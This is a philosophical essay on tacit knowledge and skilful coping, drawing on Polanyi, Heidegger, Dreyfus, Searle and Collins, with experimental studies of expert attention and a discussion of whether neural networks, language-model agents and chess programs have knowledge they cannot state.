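# Tacit Knowledge and Skilful Coping in Artificial Agents

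## What tacit knowledge is, and what is being asked about machines

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that guides what people do although they have not put it into words, and perhaps could not. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." His example, still the usual one, is that most people can recognise a familiar face among thousands, but when asked how, they describe a nose or a hairline in terms that fit many other people.

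Pictures do not fully capture the knowledge we use to recognise a face. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, described a slide file of 550 facial characteristics that the British police used at the time. A witness chose the eyes, lips and chin closest to those of the remembered face, and the police combined them into a likeness, which served as only one clue among others. Even a real photograph can be insufficient for recognition. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over pictures of a suspected accomplice named Gold, and recognised him only in a film of Gold walking about.

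Computer programs can now recognise faces too, and their makers often cannot say which features the programs use. Whether such a program knows something it cannot tell, or merely does something nobody can explain, depends a good deal on what we take tacit knowledge to be.

### Polanyi's account

Polanyi worked out the idea in his Gifford Lectures. Mullins (2024), in *An Introduction to Michael Polanyi's Gifford Lectures*, dates the two sets to 1951 and 1952. Large parts of them went into the 1958 book *Personal Knowledge*. One lecture, published by the Polanyi Society as *Two Kinds of Awareness* (2024), uses the example of a person driving in a nail. The person attends to both the nail and the hammer, but differently. They watch the nail and guide the blow by the feelings in their palm and fingers, without focusing on those feelings. They feel the hammer's head striking the nail, not the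 handle pressing on their hand. Polanyi called the awareness of the nail *focal* and the awareness of the feelings in the palm *subsidiary*. To be subsidiarily aware of something is to rely on it in order to attend to something else.

*The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) describes tacit knowing as always attending *from* clues, the "proximal" term, *to* the thing they bear on, the "distal" term. When someone recognises a face, the features are proximal and the face is distal. Someone who first uses a stick to feel their way in the dark notices jerks against the hand, but with practice they feel the far end touching things instead. Language has the same structure. Polanyi received letters in several languages, and before passing one to his son, who read only English, he had to look again to see which language it was in. He had read the words closely, but had attended only to their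 meaning.

Polanyi called joining the clues into a whole "integration", and attending to the clues themselves tends to undo it. A pianist who concentrates on their fingers may have to stop playing. Polanyi could tie a bow tie by touch, and once tried to teach his son by dividing the task into four operations. After a few demonstrations he could no longer do it himself, and he recovered the skill only by putting the division out of mind and thinking of the bow. He could state each operation, having just demonstrated them one by one, but he could not attend to them and rely on them at the same time. These are anecdotes, and Polanyi allowed that the loss is hardly ever complete. But Martin Heidegger had already built an account of everyday action in the 1920s around the observation that people stop noticing a tool while they use it, and Hubert Dreyfus later used that account to argue against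 artificial intelligence.

Subsidiary clues can be conscious or unconscious. A skier racing down a slope is intensely aware of controlling every part of the body, but cannot say what principles keep it balanced. In a 1950s experiment, by contrast, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. Polanyi also drew on a 1949 experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock at the right syllables, but could not identify which ones they were. Eriksen disputed the result in 1956 and accepted it in 1960. It is good evidence that people can tell things apart without being able to report the basis, but, as Polanyi conceded, it covers a narrow range and does not explain how the clues combine.

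Explicit knowledge, the contrasting term, is knowledge stated in words or symbols that its holder can consult. Polanyi held that it never stands alone, because somebody has to understand it and apply it, and no further statement does that job. The bicycle is the standard case. A rider who starts to tip by an angle α must steer into a curve towards that side, with a radius *r* that depends on the speed *v*:

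r ∝ v²/α

A cyclist going twice as fast must steer a curve four times as wide to correct the same tilt. Almost no cyclist knows this rule, and memorizing it will not keep anyone upright. In *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, Tsoukas (2002) points out that maps have the same limitation, since a reader still has to match even the most detailed map to the streets. This limitation underlies Polanyi's broader thesis that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge.

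### What "tacit" can mean

"We can know more than we can tell" is a good slogan but unclear. In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, Thornton asks whether it means that we cannot tell at a given moment or cannot ever tell, and Polanyi's opening pages do not settle the question. People use the slogan in at least three senses.

In the mildest sense, tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has yet stated but someone could. The person who has it may have left it out or may be unable to state it. The cyclist's rule is an example, since a physicist can work it out by studying cyclists. Malik (2021) calls this the weak concept in *Tacit Knowing*, following the education scholar Georg Hans Neuweg, and notes that it is compatible with intellectualism, the view that knowing how to do something consists in knowing some truth about how to do it.

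In a much stronger sense, knowledge is tacit if no one, holder or observer, could ever state it. Malik ascribes this view to Polanyi. The bow tie example shows that the ascription needs some care, and Polanyi himself granted that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill. But he replied that such studies are always incomplete, because a list of fragments leaves out the knack of coordinating them. He also thought that teaching does not refute him, because an instructor's words work only if the pupil discovers something by trying, and the instructor could not have put that discovery into words. On this view, the main thing that cannot be stated is the act of putting the clues together, rather than any single clue. Tsoukas uses this point to criticise the management writers Nonaka and Takeuchi, who treat tacit knowledge as something that awaits conversion into explicit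 knowledge. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Tacit Knowledge* discusses a book by Gascoigne and Thornton, who are among those seeking a middle ground. They defend a kind of knowledge that nobody can codify in context-independent terms, but that a person on the spot can convey by pointing and saying "like this".

In the remaining meaning, tacit knowledge cannot be stated because it is an ability, such as a sense of balance. One can describe an ability, but the description is not the ability itself. Malik calls this the broad sense, in which tacit knowing is a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. It goes back to the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who separated knowing *how* to do something from knowing *that* something is true. Ryle argued that no stock of truths would turn a stupid player into a clever one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's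 *Knowledge How* also sets out his further argument that using a truth is itself something one can do intelligently or stupidly.

Suppose an engineer works out the rule that a skilled system follows and writes it down. If "tacit" means unstated, the system's knowledge is no longer tacit, but if it means a disposition, the knowledge is still tacit because writing down the rule hasn't changed the system.

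The sociologist Harry Collins sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds by why it stays unsaid, though most real skills mix all three. *Relational* tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", as Collins puts it in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*: people keep secrets, or it does not occur to them that a newcomer needs telling. Collins found it in the 1970s in British laboratories that were trying to copy a new gas laser. No scientist there got one to work from written sources alone; each needed personal contact. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is tied to the human body, as in balancing on a bicycle. Our reactions are too slow for us to steer by a formula for balancing, though Collins remarks that a robot with faster reactions might. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community. A machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still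 pass depends on shared standards. Collins thinks that people can in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but that nobody can at present foresee how to spell out the collective kind.

The early laser builders needed a short top lead because its inductance mattered, but they did not necessarily know this. They copied designs in which the lead happened to be short. Thornton objects that what they had may well be tacit but is hardly knowledge, since nobody was sensitive to the length of the lead and the success came from the copying. Any account of tacit knowledge faces a similar difficulty. Stressing that nothing can be said makes it doubtful that anything is known, while saying what is known makes it less obviously tacit. Thornton's objection may also apply to machines that learn from examples of human work, since their case is similar.

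### Written rules and learned weights

A *rule-based program* follows rules that people have written, each giving the step to take when certain conditions hold. When the program files a letter or rejects a loan application, a programmer can point to the lines responsible. To write such a program for recognising faces, someone would first have to say what distinguishes one face from another.

A *neural network* works differently. It consists of many simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers that reach it by "weights", adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function:

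output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the network's weights. It compares the network's output with the desired output over a very large number of examples, and after each batch it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The trained network is disposed to produce a particular name when given a particular picture. Anyone with access can print out every weight, but the printout contains no explicit statements about features such as noses.

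A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions. It becomes an *agent* when a program runs it in a loop. The program gives the model a task and a record of what has happened so far. The model produces text, some of which is a request to search the web, run code or edit a file. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the record, and runs the model again. The agent's instructions and notes are text it can consult, so they are explicit in the ordinary sense, while how it uses them depends on the model's weights.

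Learned dispositions revived an old question because they upset a tidy argument. People cannot say how they recognise a face; a program does only what somebody has managed to say; therefore no program will recognise faces. The second premise held for written rules. It fails for a network, which needs examples of the skill and no account of it. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, describe a webcam system that identifies up to 30 people at once. One component turns each face into a list of numbers whose individual meaning nobody can interpret, and a special memory matches the list block by block and takes a majority vote. The system, they write, "knows more than it can tell". (Two of the four work for the company that sells it.)

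Chuma and colleagues find a similar pattern in systems that search for moves or proofs. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had answered Polanyi that problem-solving needs nothing tacit. In his account, a generator proposes candidates, a test recognises a solution, and rules of thumb that people can state guide the search. Chuma and colleagues argue that the line of systems from the Go program AlphaGo to the theorem-prover AlphaProof supports half of this. A network proposes candidates and an exact checker accepts or rejects them, but the search is guided by learned weights rather than rules that people can state. The success of the search does not settle whether the contents of those weights are impossible to state or just haven't been stated yet.

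### Three claims about a machine

The claim that "the system knows more than it can tell" can mean several things, and people who argue about it often have different meanings in mind.

The claim that a machine has tacit knowledge may be about its *behaviour*, meaning that it acts as if it had the skill. Tests can settle this if they include cases unlike those in training, but we learn little from such tests about how the machine succeeds. A long enough table of stored answers could pass an arithmetic exam without calculating, and a sieve, in one of Collins's comparisons, sorts stones better than a person does.

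The claim that a machine has tacit knowledge may be about its *inner workings*, meaning that something inside the machine does the job that tacit knowledge does in a person. Chuma and colleagues use "tacit" in this structural sense. They call information tacit if it shapes what a system retrieves and infers without taking the form of a proposition that the system can state. They leave open whether their memory system itself knows anything. Supporting a claim about inner workings requires examining the machine's internals, or at least finding patterns of success and error that only one sort of mechanism would produce.

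Or it may be a claim about the *knower*, that the machine itself knows. Collins denies this because, in his view, animals and machines can do things but do not share our social and intentional life, so we should not speak of them as having knowledge. Tsoukas, explaining Polanyi, requires a person who links the clues to what they bear on. Malik reports a related dispute about human infants. The linguist Noam Chomsky credited them with tacit knowledge of the universal principles of grammar. The philosopher Thomas Nagel replied that people must in principle be able to bring to mind what they know, and he compared the child's language learning to digestion. One can accept that the child has the inner structure and still agree with Nagel.

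Typing shows how easily the claims are confused. A skilled typist, a beginner hunting for keys and a robot may all produce the same page. Thornton suggests that the typist has tacit knowledge of where the keys are, the beginner has explicit knowledge, and the robot has none. Collins focuses on the task instead and counts mechanising it as one way of making it explicit, so a typing robot makes a human typist's knowledge a little less tacit, even if they work in different buildings. Thornton finds this bizarre because the typist's own grasp of the keyboard has not changed.

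How much the three claims differ depends on the account of knowledge behind them. On a Rylean account, knowing how to type is largely a matter of typing well and adapting sensibly when something changes. A machine that did this across a wide enough range of circumstances would arguably know how to type, whatever its internal workings. On Polanyi's account, tacit knowing is a relation between two kinds of awareness. Typing well does not establish that a machine has either kind, so even a machine that typed faultlessly might lack tacit knowledge.

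## Skilful coping and breakdown in human action

Polanyi's carpenter watches the nail and only feels the hammer. Heidegger had already used the hammer in *Being and Time* (1927) to ask what makes something a tool. He thought philosophers were wrong to start with bare objects that have properties such as extension, and then try to add usefulness.

Heidegger began with how people use things, and called those things *equipment*. He held that, strictly speaking, no piece of equipment exists on its own. A pen is for writing, and it is a pen only in relation to ink, paper, a blotting pad, a table and a lamp. Each item is there "in order to" do something, which also relates it to the thing someone is making and the person who will use that thing. A shoemaker's needle, for example, is for making a shoe, which is for someone to wear.

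Someone who is hammering well pays attention to the work and not to the hammer. Heidegger said that the tool "withdraws", and he called a tool in use like this *ready-to-hand*. The same hammer is *present-at-hand* when someone looks at it as an object with a certain weight and shape. Looking at it in that way, however closely, will not reveal its readiness-to-hand. But use has "its own kind of sight", which Heidegger called circumspection, a practical looking-around that guides the hand.

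In his reading of Heidegger, Hubert Dreyfus (2007) insisted that equipment does not become implicit when it withdraws. If it did, the carpenter would have an unnoticed mental description of the hammer that could be made explicit. Dreyfus held that there is no such description and that we "just cope".

### Unusable, missing, in the way

People notice equipment mostly when something disturbs their use of it. Heidegger described three such disturbances, and each brings something different to light.

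A tool may be *unusable*, as when a hammer's head is loose. The carpenter discovers this by hammering, not by inspecting the hammer and listing its properties. The hammer then becomes conspicuous, and the carpenter notices how it looks but still sees it as a hammer that needs mending. The carpenter also notices what the hammer is for, which they did not have to think about while it worked, and with that the whole workshop in which they had been working all along.

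The tool may be *missing*. When the carpenter reaches for the hammer and it is not there, the nails and boards become obtrusive, and the more urgent the job, the more they look like useless stuff. Heidegger thought that people who find a tool missing see for the first time what it was for and what it went with. According to a translators' note in the English edition of *Being and Time*, the remaining things appear as present-at-hand "and no more" only in this case.

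An obstacle can also interrupt work when nothing is broken or missing, as when a stack of timber covers the bench. Heidegger called this obstinacy, and he included matters that a person has "no time" for but must still deal with. An obstacle reveals the order of the work, particularly what someone must attend to before anything else can happen.

Heidegger supported all of this with descriptions that readers can check against their own experience, not with data. The descriptions are good, but people sometimes infer too much from them. A disturbance reveals how a tool, a task and a setting are connected, but not the carpenter's skill. Carpenters learn nothing about how they swing a hammer when its handle snaps, so we should not expect a breakdown to turn tacit knowledge of Polanyi's sort into explicit knowledge.

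### The body and the pull of the situation

The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty was more interested in the movement of the body. One of his examples is an organist who quickly adjusts to an unfamiliar organ with more or fewer keyboards than usual. White, in *Hubert Dreyfus*, explains that Merleau-Ponty used the case to distinguish the space our bodies inhabit from objective space, measurable with a ruler. Merleau-Ponty also held that people keep moving towards a "maximal grip" on what they are dealing with, as when a gallery visitor steps back from a large painting until both the whole and the detail are clear.

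Dreyfus used the term *skilful coping* to bring together Heidegger's account of tools and Merleau-Ponty's account of the body. It means responding fluently and without reflection to what a situation calls for. In a passage Rouse quotes in *Coping with Intentionality*, Dreyfus says that people feel a "tension" when their situation departs from the best relation between body and surroundings, and they move to relieve it. For example, if someone stands too close during a conversation, the other person shifts back until the distance feels right, probably without knowing what the distance was. Dreyfus concluded that such action can be purposive without anyone having a purpose in mind, and that it needs no mental representation of the goal.

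Coping in this sense requires the object to be present. Rouse observes that a person can think about a basketball that is not there, but anyone who dribbles without a ball is only pretending. Coping also fails differently from thought. When a person expects one more stair than there is, they stumble and for a moment have no practical grip on anything, rather than simply holding a false opinion about the staircase.

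### Five stages of skill

In a 1980 report for the US Air Force, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, described how people learn to cope in this way. Their model has five stages, and a driver approaching a bend can illustrate all of them.

A *novice* follows rules about features that anyone can recognise without experience, such as slowing to 20 miles an hour before a bend. An *advanced beginner* has driven enough to recognise things that an instructor can point to but not define, such as the sound of a straining engine, and uses maxims that refer to them. A *competent* driver notices too much to attend to it all, so they choose a goal, such as getting round the bend quickly because they are late, and attend to what matters for it. They still work out what to do, and because they chose the plan, they are relieved if it succeeds and shaken if it fails. A *proficient* driver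 feels on a wet bend that the car is going too fast, without working it out, but still has to decide whether to brake or just ease off the accelerator. An *expert* eases off immediately, without having to decide.

The Dreyfus brothers thought that experts stop using the rules they learned as novices, rather than applying them faster or unconsciously. Their best evidence concerns the instructor pilots whom White describes. The instructors taught beginners a rule for the order in which to scan the instruments, and believed that they followed it themselves. Air Force psychologists recorded the instructors' eye movements in simulated flight and found that they did not follow the rule. Their scanning order changed from one situation to another and seemed to fit no rule at all. Hubert Dreyfus built much of his critique of artificial intelligence on the idea that experts no longer rely on rules.

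The model has some awkward consequences. Dreyfus held that when a chess master has to deliberate, something has disrupted the master's intuitive response. That would make long calculation a sign of trouble, although strong players calculate in most serious games. White raises another problem with the case of a tennis player who has never learned a forehand and chops at every ball, but always finds the best available chop without pausing. Dreyfus was willing to call her an expert. A rival who stops to learn a forehand drops back to mere competence while she learns it, even though she may end up much the better player. "Expert" in this model therefore describes how someone acts, and is only loosely connected to how good they are.

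### Dreyfus and McDowell on concepts

The philosopher John McDowell thought that Dreyfus had left the mind out of skilled action. Despite their heated exchange, both held that a person of practical wisdom responds to the particular situation. According to Coeckelbergh (2018), in *Skillful coping with and through technologies*, McDowell claimed that concepts and reasons are at work in unreflective action and are evident in it. He did not claim that experts deliberate before they act. People on their way out of the door can generally say at once where they are going and why, which gives McDowell's view some support.

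Dreyfus called this view a myth. In *The return of the myth of the mental* (2007), he argued that a fully absorbed person's skill has content that is neither conceptual nor linguistic. He held that the reasons experts give afterwards are rationalisations, which they construct from rules they remember but no longer use. He also rejected the weaker claim that skilled action involves only a very thin concept, such as a bare "this" that picks out the hammer in the hand, because a person absorbed in hammering does not take the hammer *as* anything.

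The instructor pilots only partly support Dreyfus's argument. They were wrong about the order in which they looked at their instruments, but they presumably knew that they were checking them and why. John Searle, another philosopher who argued with Dreyfus, similarly said that a tennis player means to win the point but need not form a separate intention about the angle of the racket. Dreyfus partly agreed, but replied that this account leaves out the spin, angle and timing, which distinguish the expert from a novice who also means to win the point.

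Some of the disagreement is about the word "concept". White reports Rouse's distinction between a descriptive and a normative account. On the descriptive account, conceptual content is present or operative while a person acts. On the normative account, an action belongs to the conceptual domain if it is appropriate to assess it by rational standards. For example, a chess master's instant move can be criticised as a blunder, whatever went through the master's head. Dreyfus's descriptions of absorption count against the descriptive account but not against the normative one. He also acknowledged that how conceptual thought grows out of nonconceptual coping was an open question.

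Dreyfus also wrote that monitoring what we are doing while we do it "degrades performance to at best competence", a claim that psychologists can test.

### What happens when experts watch themselves

In 2002, Beilock, Carr and colleagues reported two experiments on this in *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive*. In the first, 21 students who were experienced golfers putted on an indoor green, trying to stop the ball on a square of tape between 1.2 and 1.5 metres away. After 20 practice putts, they took 20 while attending to their swing, saying "stop" when the club head finished its follow-through. They took another 20 while listening to a series of tones and saying "tone" whenever they heard a particular one. This second task is important to the design because it takes up attention without directing it at the swing.

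The golfers were less accurate when they attended to their swing, but not when they had another task to do. Their balls stopped an average of 15.1 cm from the target during practice and 13.7 cm during the tone task, a difference that could easily be chance. When they attended to their swing, the average rose to 19.4 cm, which was worse than in the tone task by a large margin of 1.26 standard deviations.

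In the second, more informative experiment, ten experienced footballers and ten novices, all right-footed, dribbled a ball around six cones, using only one foot at a time. In one condition, whenever a tone sounded, they had to say whether the inside or the outside of the foot had last touched the ball. In the other, they listened to a list of words and repeated "thorn" each time they heard it. The table gives the average times in seconds.

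| | Practice | Attending to the foot | Listening for a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, right foot | 6.85 | 8.38 | 6.55 |
| Experienced, left foot | 7.93 | 7.01 | 8.21 |
| Novice, right foot | 10.26 | 8.81 | 9.70 |
| Novice, left foot | 11.02 | 9.30 | 10.47 |

Attending to the foot slowed the experienced players by about a second and a half when they used their right foot and sped them up when they used their left, so that they were faster with their worse foot. The same people did the same odd task with both feet, so the difference must have something to do with how well practised each foot was. The groups were small, and each time is an average of only two runs per player. The practice runs also came first, so the novices may have improved on them partly because they had warmed up. This does not affect the comparison between the two attention conditions, because Beilock and colleagues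 varied their order. Beilock and Gray (2012), in *From attentional control to attentional spillover*, again found that expert golfers putted least accurately when they had to attend to the swing.

Beilock and colleagues draw on the psychologist Richard Masters's explanation that practice joins the steps of a skill into one routine that runs quickly. Attention splits the routine back into separate steps, which adds a chance of error at each join. Polanyi's pianist, who has to stop when they think about their fingers, would be an extreme case. Masters called this splitting "breakdown", a narrower use of the word than the one that comes from Heidegger.

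Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain, in *Putting Pressure on Theories of Choking*, accept that attention to movement can spoil a skilled performance, but deny that this makes skilled performance thoughtless. They argue that the laboratory tasks are far too easy for experts. In an earlier study by Beilock and Carr, golfers made 70 putts from one spot 1.5 metres from the target, and in a study by Rob Gray, baseball players swung at several hundred virtual pitches that came at only two speeds. Thinking has little to contribute to such tasks, but may contribute much more against a good pitcher in a close game. They also object that the instructions were strange. Drivers told to look out for red cars and name the make would probably drive worse, although keeping an eye on nearby cars is part of driving well.

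The philosopher Barbara Montero presses the same objection in The Brains Blog's *Choking Under Pressure* (2016). Golfers do not normally attend to the features of the swing that experimenters ask about, and an unfamiliar focus might disturb a fast performer more than a slow one. She cites Suss and Ward (2010), in which expert shooters shot just as well when monitoring the trigger finger as when attending to something irrelevant. Montero also takes up the psychologist Anders Ericsson's view that a skill stops improving once it becomes automatic. Most of us, for example, have tied our shoes thousands of times and are no better at it than we were years ago. On this view, people who become really good keep thinking about what they do, at least in training.

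These replies succeed against the claim that experts never think while they act, but they do not fully explain the results with footballers. The strangeness of the instruction cannot alone explain why it harmed performance with the right foot and helped with the left. It seems safest to conclude that practice changes which kinds of attention help. Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain (2016), in *Cognition in Skilled Action*, propose a "meshed" form of control, in which thought and automatic processes work together in nearly all skilled action. Christensen, Bicknell and colleagues, in *The Sense of Agency and Its Role in Strategic Control*, use two case studies of mountain biking to argue that expert riders are aware in some detail of how far an outcome was their own doing and how far it came from outside causes. Two cases cannot establish much, but they suggest that expert riding is not purely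 automatic.

### Conditions for a breakdown

If experts often think while they act fluently, a breakdown cannot simply be the moment at which thinking starts. Heidegger gave no formal definition, but his three disturbances have enough in common to supply one. A breakdown occurs when all of these conditions hold:

1. **Activity.** An agent is in the middle of doing something for some end.
2. **Reliance.** The activity depends on something that the agent is not attending to at the time, such as a tool, a clear workbench or a practised movement.
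3. **Interruption.** What the agent relied on fails, is absent or is obstructed, and the activity cannot go on as before.
4. **Redirection.** Because of the interruption, the agent itself changes how it is directed at its task. It turns to what it had been relying on, as something to mend, replace or get round so that the task can continue.

A cracked hammer in a drawer meets none of the conditions for breakdown, since nobody is using it. A beginner who checks parts against a list and finds a screw missing is interrupted, but was already attending to the screws, so the reliance condition fails. An organist who adjusts to an unfamiliar keyboard without pausing has dealt with a change but has not been interrupted. If a piano slips out of tune and only the audience notices, the pianist has not had a breakdown.

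The golfers who said "stop" did not have one either. The experimenters first redirected the golfers' attention, and their putting got worse as a result, but the fourth condition requires the reverse order. The experiments instead support the second condition, because they indicate that skilled people depend on processes they do not ordinarily attend to.

Redirection can happen without words. A carpenter who stops, turns the hammer over and knocks the head back on has met the condition without putting anything into words, even silently, so Dreyfus and McDowell could both accept the condition. But the redirection must take place in the agent. When a robot's gripper jams and an engineer spots the fault, the engineer's attention has moved to the gripper. For the robot to have had a breakdown, the robot itself would have to turn from the task to the gripper because the jam had stopped its work.

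## The background, and the argument that rules cannot capture it

To follow even a simple instruction, people draw on skills, habits and shared practices that the instruction does not mention. Philosophers call these *the background*. Hubert Dreyfus's best-known argument against artificial intelligence was that nobody could put the background into a computer.

### What an instruction leaves out

John Searle's examples are mostly ordinary requests. A customer in a restaurant orders a steak. If the restaurant delivers it to the customer's house encased in concrete, it has not filled the order, although nothing in the words rules this out. "Cut" has the same dictionary meaning in "cut the grass" and "cut the cake", yet someone who stabs the lawn with a kitchen knife, or runs a mower over the cake, has not done what they were told. Searle also offered the sentence "Sam opened the sun". We know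 every word, but we don't know what Sam would have to do to make the sentence true, because nobody has a practice of opening suns.

*Dreyfus on AI* (Sharkey, 2023) quotes Dreyfus's own example, the phrase "stay near me". It can mean "press up against me" when said to a child in a crowd, and "stand one mile away" when one astronaut says it to another on the moon.

If we add clauses to the order for steak, such as "on a plate", "within the hour" and "no concrete", the waiter has to interpret each of those too, and the list has no obvious end. Searle concluded that a sentence or thought determines what would satisfy it only relative to a set of capacities that are not themselves thoughts, which he called the Background. He distinguished it from the Network, the other beliefs and wishes that a given belief depends on. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *speech acts and intentionality*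 describes the Network as a mainstream idea and the Background as a less widespread one. The contentious claim is that the Background represents nothing. Searle had earlier called it a set of "assumptions", but he admitted that the word was close to a contradiction, since an assumption has content.

Searle treated the Background as a feature of each person's mind. Dreyfus, following Heidegger, also included the equipment, purposes and social roles that people grow up with. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, describe it as part of our socialisation rather than something we think. Neither Searle nor Dreyfus regarded it as a store of unconscious beliefs. Heidegger's teacher Edmund Husserl did, and he spent twenty-five years trying to spell out what people take for granted about everyday objects. He kept having to include more, and at seventy-five he called the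 work an "infinite task".

### Rules for applying rules

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein gave a reason to think that people must at some point apply a rule without another rule to guide them. A teacher asks a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil is correct up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that this continues the series in the same way. The teacher can give another rule for applying "add 2" to large numbers, but the pupil may misapply that one too. If applying a rule always required another rule, nobody could ever apply one. People do apply rules, so at some point they must simply act as their training has led them to.

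Something other than a rule therefore has to end the regress, but it need not be human. A processor instructed to add two numbers needs no rule about what "add" means, because its circuits carry out the addition. Its wiring ends the regress, as training does in a person, so the regress alone is no objection to machines. Dreyfus needed another reason to expect trouble, and he found one in the problem of relevance.

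### The frame problem

One version of this is the *frame problem*. When something changes, a system that stores facts about the world must determine which of them still hold and which to revise. Dreyfus (2007) used a classroom as an example in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, and a small program shows the difficulty.

Suppose the program's stored facts are that the window is shut, the room is warm, the lights are on and the blackboard has writing on it. The program opens the window, and a rule tells it that the window is now open. No rule tells it that the writing is still there. A programmer can add a statement that opening a window leaves the blackboard alone, but will then need one for the lights, and so on for every pairing of an action with a fact it does not affect. With *A* actions and *F* facts, the number of extra statements is roughly

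A × F

so a hundred actions and a thousand facts call for up to a hundred thousand statements, nearly all of them recording that nothing happens.

Logicians found ways to shorten the list, such as having the program assume that every fact persists unless a rule says otherwise. This works for the blackboard, but unless somebody thought of the papers on the desk beforehand, the program will wrongly assume that they stay put when it is windy. Dreyfus was more concerned with this wider problem. A teacher who knows the room takes it for granted that writing "open windows" on the board will not open them, ignores the chalk dust in the corners, and goes to the window when it gets too warm.

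Marvin Minsky, who headed the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT, proposed that programmers store descriptions, called "frames", of typical situations such as a birthday party, each listing the facts that normally matter there. The frame problem is not named after these frames. Dreyfus replied that the program would first have to recognise the situation as a birthday party. It would need another frame to do that, and then some way of determining when to use that frame. Wiring in the recognition step helps less here than it does with addition, because the designer would have to know in advance which features make a situation a party. Betting on a horse race is harder still. A bettor can usually rely on the horse's age, jockey and past performance, but the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. People would never have put such a fact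 on a list, but they can see that it matters when they come across it.

### The argument in premises

Dreyfus restated his case many times over four decades. At its simplest it runs:

1. Skill rests on a background.
2. Nobody can fully state the background as facts and rules.
3. Computers work only on stated facts and rules.
4. So computers lack the skill.

The first premise could be about people only, or about anything that can do the task. It is plausible as a claim about people, and the instructor pilots whose eyes did not follow their own scanning rule give it some support. But a conclusion about computers requires the broader claim that nothing can do the task without a background, and evidence about people cannot establish that. We could instead define "skill" as the human way of doing the task. The conclusion would then be easier to defend but less interesting, since a computer might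 lack the skill and still do everything that a skilled person does.

The evidence for the second premise, that nobody can fully state the background, is mainly a record of failed attempts. Around 1970, researchers at MIT wrote programs for "microworlds". One of them, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, obeyed typed commands about a set of blocks. The researchers hoped to make the microworlds more realistic and join them together, but they never managed to. Winograd lost faith in the project and began teaching Heidegger in his computer science course. Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggest that everyday physics has been so hard to write down because there may be no theory of it to find. A child who plays with liquids and solids for several years may simply learn to recognise typical cases and respond to them.

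They say only that this *may* be so, and they are right to be cautious, since twenty years of failure cannot prove that a task is impossible. The examples do not prove it either, although they make it doubtful that anyone could state the whole background at once. Anyone can still state a particular piece of it, such as that a steak should not come encased in concrete.

The third premise, that computers work only on stated facts and rules, must have seemed the safest of the three in the 1960s. It has since been challenged the most, and the history of computer chess shows how those challenges began.

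### Chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus reviewed the field for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He noted that the chess program Simon had written with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Later accounts turned this remark about one game into a prediction. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, found press reports from the 1980s and 1990s claiming Dreyfus had said that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. Dreyfus himself lost to an MIT program called MacHACK in 1967. In 2017 the philosopher Daniel Dennett was still saying that Dreyfus had thought computers would never play good chess.

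Dreyfus always denied having said that computers could never play chess at world-champion level. Chess is a formal game, he said, so they could in principle. Martin and Williams find that his 1965 report supports him, since in it he allows that a computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit. But he also lists chess there among the "uncomputable games", by which he meant uncomputable in practice. As they reconstruct it, his reason was a disjunctive argument that lists the ways a computer might manage the game and rules out each one.

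A computer could not feasibly trace every possible continuation of a chess game. The engineer Claude Shannon estimated that there are at least 10¹²⁰ possible games, and that a one-megahertz machine would need 10⁹⁰ years to work through them.

Or it might use a shortcut, as a computer called Nimrod did at the 1951 Festival of Britain. Nimrod played nim, in which two players take turns removing matches from rows. A player may take any number of matches from one row, and whoever takes the last match wins. To find a winning move, write the number of matches in each row in binary and put a 1 under each column that has an odd number of 1s. For rows of 3, 4 and 5:

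| Row | In binary |
|---|---|
| 3 | 011 |
| 4 | 100 |
| 5 | 101 |
| Result | 010 |

The winning move is one that makes the result 000. Here, that means taking two matches from the row of three, which leaves 1, 4 and 5. The opponent must then change exactly one row, which always changes the result from 000, and the first player can restore it. An empty table also gives 000, so the opponent can never be the one to clear it. Nimrod won without looking ahead or having anything resembling a background, but nobody has found such a rule for chess.

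That leaves heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing which moves a program should follow up. Shannon had proposed this approach in 1950, and Dreyfus thought it would fail. A rule such as "do not give up a queen for a pawn" holds only other things being equal, and knowing when to break it is part of being an expert. Dreyfus pointed to the record of a player thinking aloud, which Sharkey also discusses. The player noticed that an enemy rook was undefended before starting to count out moves. Dreyfus called this noticing "zeroing in" and did not believe players could turn it into rules.

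In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It calculated on an enormous scale, but it also held 700,000 grandmaster games. When a position had occurred in one of them, Deep Blue looked up the move played and the result. A weighted formula also took account of how often players had chosen the move, how highly they ranked, and whether annotators had commented on it, and moves that scored well received a bonus. If a move had often led to victory, Deep Blue sometimes played it without calculating.

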